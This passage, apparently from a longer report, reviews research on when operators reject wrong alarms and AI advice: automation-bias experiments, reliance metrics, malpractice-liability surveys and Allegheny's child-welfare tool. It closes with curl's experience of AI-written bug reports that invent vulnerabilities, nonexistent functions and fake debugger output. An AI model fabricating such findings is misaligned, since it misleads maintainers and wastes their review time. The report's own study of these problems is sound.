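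The effect might still appear where almost every alert is false, as in the West African system described in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms*. Its survey asked 26 controllers how such alerts affected them, but controllers' reports of their own vigilance are weaker evidence than a record of their responses. There were only two true alerts in 11 months, too few for such a record to show whether controllers would still respond in time.

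## Laboratory experiments on when people reject a wrong alarm

Field records may contain too few true alerts to show how operators respond to them, as in the West African air traffic system. Laboratory volunteers can face dozens of true and false alarms in an afternoon. But they have little at stake, so the experiments are better at showing what changes people's behaviour than at predicting how often a nurse or pilot will reject a false alarm.

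### Matching responses to an alarm's reliability

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 undergraduates a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% responded to all the alarms or none.

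This probability matching is usually worse than treating all alarms alike, because people who do it ignore true alarms as readily as false ones. The table shows the difference at each of the three reliabilities and treats a missed danger and a needless response as equally bad. The last column assumes a check that is right 95% of the time.

| Alarms that are true | Right by matching | Right by the better all-or-none policy | Right by checking each alarm |
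|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.5% | 75% (ignore all) | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 75% (respond to all) | 95% |

Checking does best at every reliability, though it takes attention away from other work.

*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports that people continued to match with money at stake even when there was no pattern to find, so the hope of finding a pattern in the alarms may not fully explain why people match. Once someone described the better strategy, many of them rated it as superior. Operators might therefore benefit from seeing the arithmetic, although applying it during a busy shift is harder than agreeing with it on paper.

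### False alarms and misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the damage from false alarms with the damage from misses. Their 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In each of 80 half-minute trials, the students had to report whether the gauge had left its safe range, which it did in half the trials.

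One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 safe trials. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the failures. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

The false alarms did more harm than the misses. Students who received false alarms were worse at telling failures from safe trials (d′ = 2.04) than students whose alarm missed failures (2.61) or students with no alarm (3.03). They took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.4 seconds for students with the perfect alarm. Their tracking also suffered while the alarm was silent, although this alarm never missed a failure.

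Even so, these students rejected false alarms selectively. They agreed with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, so they were right about roughly 58 of the 72 alarms, or 81%. They would have been right 56% of the time if they had obeyed every alarm, and about 51% of the time by matching. Checking was much better than either, but the students would apparently have done better still with the alarm switched off.

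The comparison between the two kinds of error is not quite fair. The alarm prone to false alarms sounded in 72 trials and the one prone to misses in only 8, so the frequent interruptions may have caused some of the harm. Each group also had only about eight students.

Students whose alarm missed some failures caught 95% of them, while students whose alarm gave false warnings rejected only 65% of those warnings. Allegheny's call workers were likewise better at noticing danger without a warning than at recognising a false warning.

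### Following a wrong prompt

The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment knew that their alarms were poor, but a mostly reliable aid gives people less reason to check. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without such an aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

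Eighty students tracked a target, pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half had a computer that told them when to act. The experimenters told these students that the gauges and map were always accurate but that the computer was not. Across 100 events, the computer gave six wrong instructions and failed to report six events.

On average, the students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six. They guessed that the computer's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they did not follow the wrong ones because they overrated the computer. Students who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of the wrong instructions.

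The aided students also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, compared with 0.18 for the unaided group. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated such results as a warning about modern cockpit design. But overall, the aided students responded correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for the unaided group. They made about 11 more correct responses than the unaided group on the 88 events the computer handled properly, and about 6 fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the computer would have stopped being useful once it was wrong on about a fifth of events, unless the students became more careful as its errors increased.

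In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Neither having a second person nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction changed the number of wrong instructions followed. Students with the usual training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those taught that they must verify each instruction followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Those taught about automation bias and how it leads to errors followed 2.59, which was a reliable improvement but still more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

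### Not looking, or looking without seeing

People might follow a wrong prompt because they never look at the contrary evidence, or because they see it but give it too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by asking 70 students to imagine an aircraft in trouble. The computer reported a fire in one engine, but the gauges showed the other engine was failing. The students read how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. They usually followed the more reliable source and showed no general preference for the computer.

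This suggests that students in the flight task had not looked at the gauges, since they weighed both sources sensibly when a written scenario gave them both. The evidence is indirect, though, because a written scenario removes the workload and time pressure that might make someone discount a gauge.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what engineering students looked at while supervising a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid diagnosed the system's faults, and the students could check a diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, which then showed their readings for ten seconds.

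In the first of two experiments, 18 students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis. Of these, 11 had checked everything they needed to and seven had not. Students who caught the error spent longer on readings that contradicted the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual on them, as if clicking from habit.

In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped each of 88 students' simulations as soon as the student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not opened every necessary reading, and four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, but the flow they had looked at was much too low. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed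 it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

Discounting therefore seems to be the least common of the three problems, at least when the readings are unambiguous and people know how to interpret them. The four inattentive students also show that a computer log can record that a doctor opened a patient's chart before accepting an alert, but not whether the doctor took in the information in it.

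The effect of the advice's form is less clear. Manzey and colleagues describe a simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice on the wing or tail. Wrong advice was more harmful when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was. But in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students followed a wrong diagnosis about as often whether the aid only diagnosed the fault, also suggested repairs, or carried them out after approval.

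### Meeting failures in training

Before Apollo 11, Richard Koos prepared the flight controllers by setting off an unfamiliar alarm in a simulation. Manzey and colleagues' second experiment tested a similar kind of preparation. The diagnostic aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and gave every student one at the end. Two of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

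A warning alone had not been enough for those nine. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that every student had practised for about four hours, passed a test in diagnosing faults by hand, and been told that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it.

Seeing one failure also had a lasting effect on checking. In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others. Their stated trust in the aid slowly recovered as it gave correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. Checking is better than general distrust because a careful check can expose a wrong diagnosis without leading the operator to reject a right one.

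The result is based on only 11 mistakes, but it agrees with an earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008). Among its 24 participants, those who experienced rare failures in training checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards. The training reduced the risk of following a wrong diagnosis, but about a fifth of the participants still followed one.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained some of their 24 participants with faults that the alarm failed to report, and told the others only that failures might occur. The first group later missed fewer unreported faults but was no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. Practice with missed faults may therefore not prepare operators to reject a false alarm.

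In these experiments, teaching people about automation bias or letting them experience a wrong diagnosis reduced the bias substantially, while general warnings and orders to verify did little. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is right if "prevent" means eliminate.

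### Measuring the rejection of wrong AI advice

When an AI system recommends a diagnosis or classification, a person who gives the right answer may have resisted bad advice, accepted good advice or agreed with the system from the start. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) tell these cases apart by asking people to answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

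*Relative self-reliance* is the share of correct initial answers that people keep after receiving wrong advice. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong initial answers that people change to the right answer after receiving correct advice.

Suppose a doctor judges 100 cases. In 20 of them, the doctor's first answer is right and the advice is wrong, and the doctor keeps the right answer in 14. Relative self-reliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%. In another 30, the doctor's first answer is wrong and the advice is right, and the doctor switches to the right answer in 18. Relative AI reliance is 18 out of 30, or 60%. The other 50 cases count towards neither measure.

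Now suppose a more persuasive display leads the doctor to switch in 24 of the 30 cases but to keep the right answer in only 10 of the 20. The doctor gains six right answers and loses four, so average accuracy rises even though relative self-reliance has fallen to 50%. A trial that reports only average accuracy can therefore fail to show that doctors are getting worse at rejecting wrong advice.

### Explanations and citations

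An explanation could help people notice that a recommendation makes no sense, or it could just make the recommendation more convincing. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies of displays that highlighted the features behind an AI system's advice. These displays improved people's use of the advice in two studies, worsened it in two and made no difference in one.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that a language model raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, relative AI reliance was higher (77%, compared with 34% otherwise), but relative self-reliance was lower (35%, compared with 92%).

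At those rates, citations do more good than harm if cases where only the model is right outnumber cases where only the physician is right by more than about four to three. The study probably met that condition, because the model's help led to nearly five times as many beneficial changes as harmful ones. Some of the difference may be due to the questions themselves, since the model's answers had supporting citations for some questions but not others. Still, the physicians seem to have treated citations more as a reason to believe an answer than as a way to check it.

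Explanations that include examples can have a similar effect. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples were more likely to adopt correct advice than people who saw only the features behind it. They were also less likely to resist wrong advice than people who received no explanation.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder result. Adding explanations in ordinary language raised the share of cases in which people used the advice appropriately by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode 37.7% of wrong advice when it came with explanations and 40.0% when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did not measurably improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

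Seeing the underlying evidence may be more useful than reading an explanation of the advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the evidence tended to report relying less on the AI system, while people who used its explanations reported relying on it more. The correlations were small, and people who already distrusted the system may have had more reason to look at the evidence.

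Doctors' distrust of AI advice is also often mistaken. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians judged the output of an AI system that gave its reasoning but did not use tools. Based on the published counts, they distrusted about 70 outputs, of which 37, just over half, were correct, and trusted about 245, of which 67 were wrong. The outputs they distrusted were still more likely to be wrong than those they trusted (47% compared with 27%). Physicians made fewer errors of both kinds with a system that used tools and showed its steps, but the two systems also differed in other ways, so the visible steps may not explain the improvement.

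### Deciding first and learning the system's limits

The most promising change to the procedure is to ask people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, cite earlier work in which this reduced overreliance and could improve the joint performance of people and AI, even when explanations were available. People who already have an answer can see when the advice differs from it, which may prompt them to look at the case again.

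The clinical evidence is less specific. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which AI gave clinicians either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but the average improvement does not show whether clinicians who decided before seeing the AI's opinion were better at rejecting wrong advice.

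Ventura and colleagues tested whether telling people about a system's weaknesses helps. They showed 418 British adults an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions, after one of five introductions. One introduction demonstrated that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the assessment. Only this introduction reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual assessments tracked the system's performance. But the set of lesions people saw mattered much more than the introduction, and their ratings did not become steadily more accurate with experience. The experiment also measured trust, which people can lose without rejecting any advice.

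There is less evidence about displaying the system's uncertainty. Ventura and colleagues showed every participant a reliability score for each assessment, so their experiment could not isolate the score's effect. One earlier study that Schemmer and colleagues list found that ordinary explanations worsened people's use of the advice, but explanations that varied with the system's confidence improved it.

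None of these recent experiments clearly shows a display that makes people reject more wrong advice without also making them reject more right advice. Having people decide before they see the advice is the best candidate, because joint performance improved, which would not have happened if people had simply become more stubborn. Training with wrong diagnoses is another candidate because it led people to check more, but Manzey and colleagues do not report how often the trained students rejected correct diagnoses.

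Prior knowledge of AI may also matter. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a national security identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its help, while those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, so the pattern may not hold for trained officers. Still, it suggests that a brief introduction to AI could make some people less critical of it.

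### Why laboratory results look worse than some field records

Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with ratings suggested by an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. These results look far worse than the records of Allegheny's call workers or American air traffic controllers, who seemed to cope fairly well with faulty scores and false alerts.

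One reason is that experimenters plant many more errors than a good system makes. In the mammogram study, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked with a model that made only its own errors. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, or 2.3%, and misled pathologists in 12. Those 12 were 0.2% of all the observations, but one in ten of those in which the model was wrong.

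The frequency of errors affects the total harm, but it does not explain why people reject a smaller share of wrong suggestions in some experiments. If anything, frequent errors should make people more suspicious. The kind of error probably matters more. An experimenter can choose wrong suggestions that look plausible, whereas some of a real system's mistakes are obvious. Estimates of automation bias in professionals' work also vary with how researchers define it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathology images, put automation bias "in its purest form" at about 7%. Time pressure did not change how often it occurred but may have made the resulting errors worse.

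Allegheny's call workers and the air traffic controllers also had their own evidence to check, while participants in many AI experiments have only the case and the advice. But Skitka's students had gauges they knew were perfectly accurate and still followed most of the wrong instructions. It may matter more that controllers watch the radar all day as their main job, while the students had to stop steering to look at a gauge.

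Volunteers are often doing an unfamiliar task, and a mistake has almost no consequences for them, but neither fact can be the whole explanation. The radiologists were doing their usual work, and experience protected them only partly. Higher stakes can also push people towards obeying a warning, as they may have done in the London police van, where officers feared losing a wanted person. The problem also occurs with human advice. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people received advice written by humans, some of it labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made them less accurate whichever label it carried.

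Experiments also restrict what people can do when they doubt an alarm. Benk and Sokol point out that the user's role shrinks when a tool offers one answer and the user can only accept or reject it. Outside the laboratory, an operator can often wait, ask a colleague, order another test or choose a response that is safe either way. Adam Hart's patient received a different treatment, and no one had to settle whether the sepsis alert was right.

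Some laboratory results may be too optimistic. The students in the life-support experiments had just completed their training, had heard that the aid could fail, and used it for two hours at most. Manzey and colleagues note that in real workplaces the effects of experience develop over months and years, during which an operator might see an aid succeed thousands of times.

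## Authority, blame and liability for overriding a warning

Laboratory volunteers who reject an alarm risk almost nothing, but a nurse or a call worker who does so may risk losing their job. Operators can therefore recognise that a warning is probably false and obey it anyway. Someone who sees only the decision could mistake this for automation bias, even though the operator weighed the evidence correctly.

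### When obeying is safer for the operator

Suppose a miss harms society five times as much as a needless response. By the cost rule, the threshold for acting is then 1 in 6, or 16.7%, and an operator should override any warning less likely than that to be true. The operator's own losses may be quite different, since wrongly complying might waste an hour while wrongly overriding might end a career. If the second loss is 500 times the first, the threshold that best protects the operator is 1 in 501, or about 0.2%.

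In the running example, a sensor raised 590 warnings, and an independent second sensor stayed silent during 475 of them. The probability of danger in those cases was 1%, far below society's threshold, so overriding all 475 would be justified. But 1% is five times the personal threshold, so an operator who thinks only of self-protection obeys every warning, and teaching this operator to read the sensors better would not change that. If a needless response counts as one unit of harm, obeying every warning causes 495 units of harm to society. Overriding the 475 would have caused about 50, including the harm from roughly five missed dangers.

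If a third independent sensor also gave no warning, the probability of danger would fall to about 0.05%, low enough for the operator to override despite the risk of blame. People who fear blame therefore want more evidence before they act on a doubt, which is a serious problem when there is no time to collect it.

The figure of 500 is invented. Most operators also care about the patient or passenger, which brings their threshold closer to society's. An organisation can narrow the gap by not punishing justified overrides that turn out badly. Outcome bias makes this hard, especially as an investigator will probably see only the five overrides that turned out badly.

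### How Allegheny's call workers disagreed with their tool

The records from Allegheny County showed that call workers often departed from wrong risk scores, but not why. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 of the hotline's staff about five years after the tool was introduced. The staff compared the score with information the model could not use. In one case, the score seemed high because the tool had counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, parents in a custody dispute kept reporting each other, and staff believed that each report raised the score.

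Their reasons were not always sound. The county had told them little about the model because it feared they would manipulate the inputs, so they experimented to learn how it scored reports and even bet informally on the next score. They generally believed that reports naming more people scored higher. This was true for parents and alleged perpetrators, but each additional child lowered the score. A worker who discounted a high score because the report named many children would have been mistaken, since the children had lowered it.

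An analytics team held a monthly meeting about how often staff overrode the "mandatory" label. Nobody interviewed knew of an official limit, but several thought they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. Some admitted they occasionally followed the tool against their own judgement. "You don't want to be accused of not using the tool," one explained. Social workers then complained about pointless investigations, and a supervisor could not easily explain the decision to them because the social workers never saw the score.

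Overriding the label also took more work because staff had to write out their reasons, a step the designers had added to make people reflect. Staff found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Some who had commented on the tool's mistakes received replies explaining why the score was right. They believed they now disagreed with it less often than before, so the selective judgement that De-Arteaga and colleagues found in the tool's first years may not have lasted.

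Pressure can also lead workers to hide their disagreement. One worker mentioned holding back on entering allegation types that might raise the score unfairly. This has much the same effect as an override, but it needs no supervisor's approval and leaves no record. It also suggests the county's fear of manipulation was reasonable.

These are the impressions of 13 people in one office, and the analytics team might describe its meetings differently. Still, the staff acted on what they believed about the meetings. A monthly count of overrides gives them reason to be cautious about overriding, even if no one intends a threat, because it does not separate justified overrides from careless ones.

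### What clinicians fear

Doctors describe similar worries. In *It's still 100% on me* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 19 American physicians discussed a scenario in which an AI tool recommended drugs and doses. They said uncertainty about their legal liability would lead them to avoid the tool's advice. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), emergency clinicians worried that ignoring an AI recommendation could lose them their team's trust or lead to legal trouble. One thought junior doctors would find such a recommendation harder to ignore.

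Fear of blame can therefore lead doctors to follow advice they have already seen, or to avoid looking at it if they have the choice. Doctors who avoid the tool don't risk being blamed for overriding it, but they also lose the benefit of its good advice.

*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a 2026 survey of hospital nurses, found the strongest intention to override among those who reported high alert fatigue, moral distress, disturbed sleep and low *psychological safety* (the belief that one can speak up in a team without punishment). If fear simply made people obey, nurses who felt unsafe should have intended to override less. Perhaps these nurses dismiss alerts quietly because they don't feel able to challenge them openly. But the survey measured intentions at a single time, so it cannot show what caused what, or whether the overrides would have been justified.

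### How mock jurors judge disagreement with AI

Lawsuits over medical AI are still too few to show how juries treat doctors who reject its advice, so researchers ask members of the public to judge invented cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) used cases in which an AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every case. American adults rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a new American sample.

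| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | Rating, 2020 survey | Rating, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In the 2020 survey, rejecting the AI's advice lowered the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the nonstandard dose lowered it by only 0.68. The patient was harmed in every version, so people judged a wrong override more harshly than equally harmful compliance. A doctor who gave standard care against the AI's advice also scored well below one whose AI had recommended it, so standard care was not a full defence.

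The 2023 ratings follow the same pattern, but rejecting the advice lowered the rating by only 0.42 points. Tacconelli and colleagues present this as a replication, which is fair because the effect runs in the same direction, but an effect a third of the size gives doctors much less reason to comply. They also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient overall. They rated standard care at 6.03 when the AI system agreed with it and 5.79 when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

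Radiologists may be more likely to be held liable for missing an abnormality if an AI system found it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in NEJM AI, in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the brain case, but 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when the system had found it.

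When the radiologist and the AI system had both missed the bleeding, telling people how often the system's "normal" results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said that such figures also made people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted AI. He suspects that many people otherwise assume the technology is always right.

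The order in which the radiologist worked also mattered. In a second experiment, 282 people read a version of the brain case in which an AI system had correctly flagged the scan. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag. When the radiologist had first read the scan without AI and then again with the flag, 74 of 140 (53%) did so, close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved. Deciding first may help people resist wrong advice, and these results suggest it might also protect them from liability when they resist advice that turns out to be right. AJMC (2026) cautions that nobody yet knows whether a second reading helps when the AI system misses the abnormality.

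### When the law encourages defensive compliance

These experiments do not establish a personal cost ratio anywhere near 500. Participants read a short story and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate, and most claims settle before trial. The stories also begin after the harm has occurred, but a doctor's legal risk depends on how likely harm is, as Tobia and colleagues point out. A doctor who is confident that the recommended dose would injure the patient should still refuse it, because following the advice would make both the injury and a lawsuit more likely.

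Operators have the strongest incentive to comply with a warning when a needless response harms nobody in particular. If a flag has a 2% chance of being right, and a radiologist who wrongly dismissed it would lose three-quarters of the resulting lawsuits, dismissing it carries up to a 1.5% chance of losing one. Few patients would sue over an extra scan. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists using AI find "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". When they comply, patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and everyone shares the expense.

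Complying with a warning can also do more serious harm. In the brain case, doctors gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug because the radiologist had reported no bleeding. A radiologist who deferred to a false warning of bleeding could deprive another stroke patient of that treatment.

### Whether organisations can make doubt safe

Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether an organisation can overcome such fears. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began studying "high-reliability organisations" at Berkeley in the mid-1980s. They did fieldwork in American air traffic control, on nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and at a Californian electricity company with a nuclear plant. According to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, these organisations could not learn by trial and error, because a major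 failure would do more harm than any lesson could justify, yet they were far more reliable than theory predicted.

The researchers credited habits such as constant training and learning from near misses. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists another of these habits, giving authority to the people closest to a danger. In the best example, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported in 1987 that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's flight deck could suspend operations without asking a superior, and that superiors did not penalise a sailor who stopped work by mistake.

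This is good evidence that a strict hierarchy can protect someone who acts on doubt. But the sailor is only free to stop. That freedom would have suited Adam Hart, who wanted to stop an infusion. A radiologist who dismisses a flag wants to continue despite a warning, and the carrier example offers less support for protecting that choice.

Scott Sagan, whose *The Limits of Safety* examines American nuclear forces, is more pessimistic. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that some accidents are unavoidable in complex systems where trouble spreads quickly. Sagan adds that organisations learn poorly from near misses. Leaders protect their reputations by blaming operators or small faults, people who fear punishment report fewer problems, and secrecy stops lessons from reaching the people who need them.

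The nuclear forces were a hard test for the high-reliability theorists because they had plenty of discipline, training and backup systems. Some of the false missile alarms support Sagan's argument. NORAD kept no record of its computers' false messages before June 1980. Petrov received a reprimand over his log, while the satellite system's designers escaped blame.

A high-reliability theorist can reply that none of those alarms led to a launch and that NORAD's repairs after June 1980 show it did learn. Sagan's side can answer that the absence of a catastrophe may be luck, and that the most thorough repairs followed an alarm serious enough to bring in the Senate. The Berkeley group's evidence was also inconclusive, because it chose organisations with good records and so could not show that less reliable ones lacked the same habits.

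Leveson, Dulac and colleagues think the two sides have talked past each other, partly because both confuse reliability with safety. On the Lion Air flights, MCAS did what its designers had specified each time the faulty sensor triggered it, which was reliable and extremely dangerous. An operator who obeys every warning is reliable in the same sense.

The two sides disagree less about blame than they seem to. Both hold that learning depends on people reporting mistakes and near misses. The carriers show that an organisation can choose not to punish honest errors. Sagan's cases suggest that it is most likely to punish them when the truth would embarrass its leaders, as it would have after Petrov's alarm.

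### Permission, time, backing and protection

Formal permission is the easiest part of an operator's freedom to override to grant, but it can have little effect alone. In Allegheny, a supervisor could cancel a "mandatory" investigation, but the monthly review and the written explanation made cancelling less attractive. The call screeners could only recommend. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) quotes one as saying, "I have very limited power."

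Support from colleagues can make up for some of this. Allegheny's staff worked in crowded cubicles and often discussed difficult cases with coworkers who weren't assigned to those cases. Someone who finds that two colleagues share their doubt has better evidence for it and less to fear from acting on it. But this help was informal, as it was for Hart.

Protection from punishment after an override works only if operators know about it beforehand. Melissa Beebe's hospital said that it punished nobody for a reasonable override. Even if that was true, it could not affect her decision, because she believed she might be punished.

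### The case for less discretion

Operators' doubts can also be careless or prejudiced. Cheng and colleagues describe a study by Albright of judges who received an algorithm's bail recommendations. The judges departed from these in ways that left a wider racial gap than the recommendations alone would have produced, and wider than in their own earlier decisions, so more freedom to disagree apparently did harm in that court.

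Allegheny's staff, by contrast, narrowed the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated. In their *Extended Analysis* of Cheng and colleagues' findings, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that if the county had investigated every child with a high score and no others, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. When staff made the decisions, the gap was 7.1 points.

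It is unclear whether the staff's decisions were also more accurate. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate by 4.5 points, but with the county's corrected data, the staff were more accurate by 2 points. Both analyses judged accuracy mainly by whether officials later removed the child or received another report, and the decision to investigate can affect either outcome.

Two other studies support giving people a tool and leaving them free to disagree with it. Rittenhouse (2026) found that racial gaps in investigations and removals narrowed after Allegheny introduced its tool. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with hundreds of child protection workers, found that giving workers access to a similar score, which they could choose whether to use, reduced children's later hospital visits for conditions associated with maltreatment without raising the number of investigations.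 But neither study compared workers who were free to disregard the tool with workers who had to follow it, so they cannot show how much that freedom contributed.

An organisation can decide where to limit discretion by comparing the harm from misses with the harm from needless responses. If a miss is five times as bad as a needless response, and more than about 17 in every 100 overridden warnings of some type prove true, obeying all of them would have done less harm. It is then reasonable to require a second person's approval for such overrides, or to block them, unless better information would let operators choose more accurately. The organisation can apply this test only if it finds out whether the overridden warnings were true, which Allegheny's monthly count did not measure.

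## Human reviewers and warnings written by AI

Software maintainers can often check whether a warning is true by reading and running the code. Their experience is therefore a good guide to a new kind of warning, in which an AI system explains in prose that code has a security flaw or an answer is wrong.

An aircraft's stick shaker, which warns pilots of a stall, feels the same whether the stall is real or not. A written warning also gives reasons to believe it, and an AI system can write these as fluently for an imaginary flaw as for a real one. It can also produce a thousand warnings almost as easily as one. Developers replace such systems within months, so what a reviewer has learned about one system's mistakes may not apply to the next.

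Daniel Stenberg, the Swedish programmer who leads the curl project, has described this in detail. curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Anyone can report a suspected *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and a small security team decides whether the report is right. In 2019 curl began paying a bounty for reports of real vulnerabilities.

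False reports were common before AI, but they were easy to dismiss. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (early 2024), Stenberg counted 415 reports under the bounty. Of these, 64 described vulnerabilities and 77 described mostly ordinary bugs. The other two-thirds described neither.

### How curl recognised invented flaws

On 28 December 2023 someone reported that part of curl could write past the end of a block of memory, a common kind of vulnerability. The report was neat, proposed a fix and came from a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne, the website that handled curl's reports. Within 19 minutes Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the flaw. He asked where it was, received a series of invented answers and closed the report that afternoon.

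Questioning bug reporters works because someone who understands a real flaw can point to the faulty line. In a case described by The Stack, a bug reporter tried to explain a bug by quoting code that was not in curl. But a reporter who pastes each question into a chatbot and sends back the reply provides no independent confirmation, however many replies they send.

In a more elaborate report from May 2025, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, evilginx (2025) supplied code for a malicious server, instructions for attacking curl with it, and purported debugger output from the resulting crash. According to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk by Stenberg, the function named in the report did not exist in curl and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report because he was still inexperienced with such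 reports.

A reviewer can check in seconds whether a function named in a warning exists in curl's code. If it doesn't, the warning cannot be right as written. Finding the function is only weak evidence for the warning, because the code is public and an AI system can easily use real names in a false claim. Reproducing the flaw takes longer but is much stronger evidence, provided that the reviewer runs the test and doesn't rely on output pasted into the report.

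Stenberg also learned to recognise AI-written text. He told his audience that no human ever began a report by apologising for finding a problem, and he listed other signs, such as perfect English and three bullet points in every paragraph. These signs are weaker evidence, since someone who has found a real flaw may use AI to describe it in a foreign language. The curl project's contributor guidelines advise people to mention any translation tools they used, because maintainers might otherwise wrongly dismiss their reports.

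### What it cost to check

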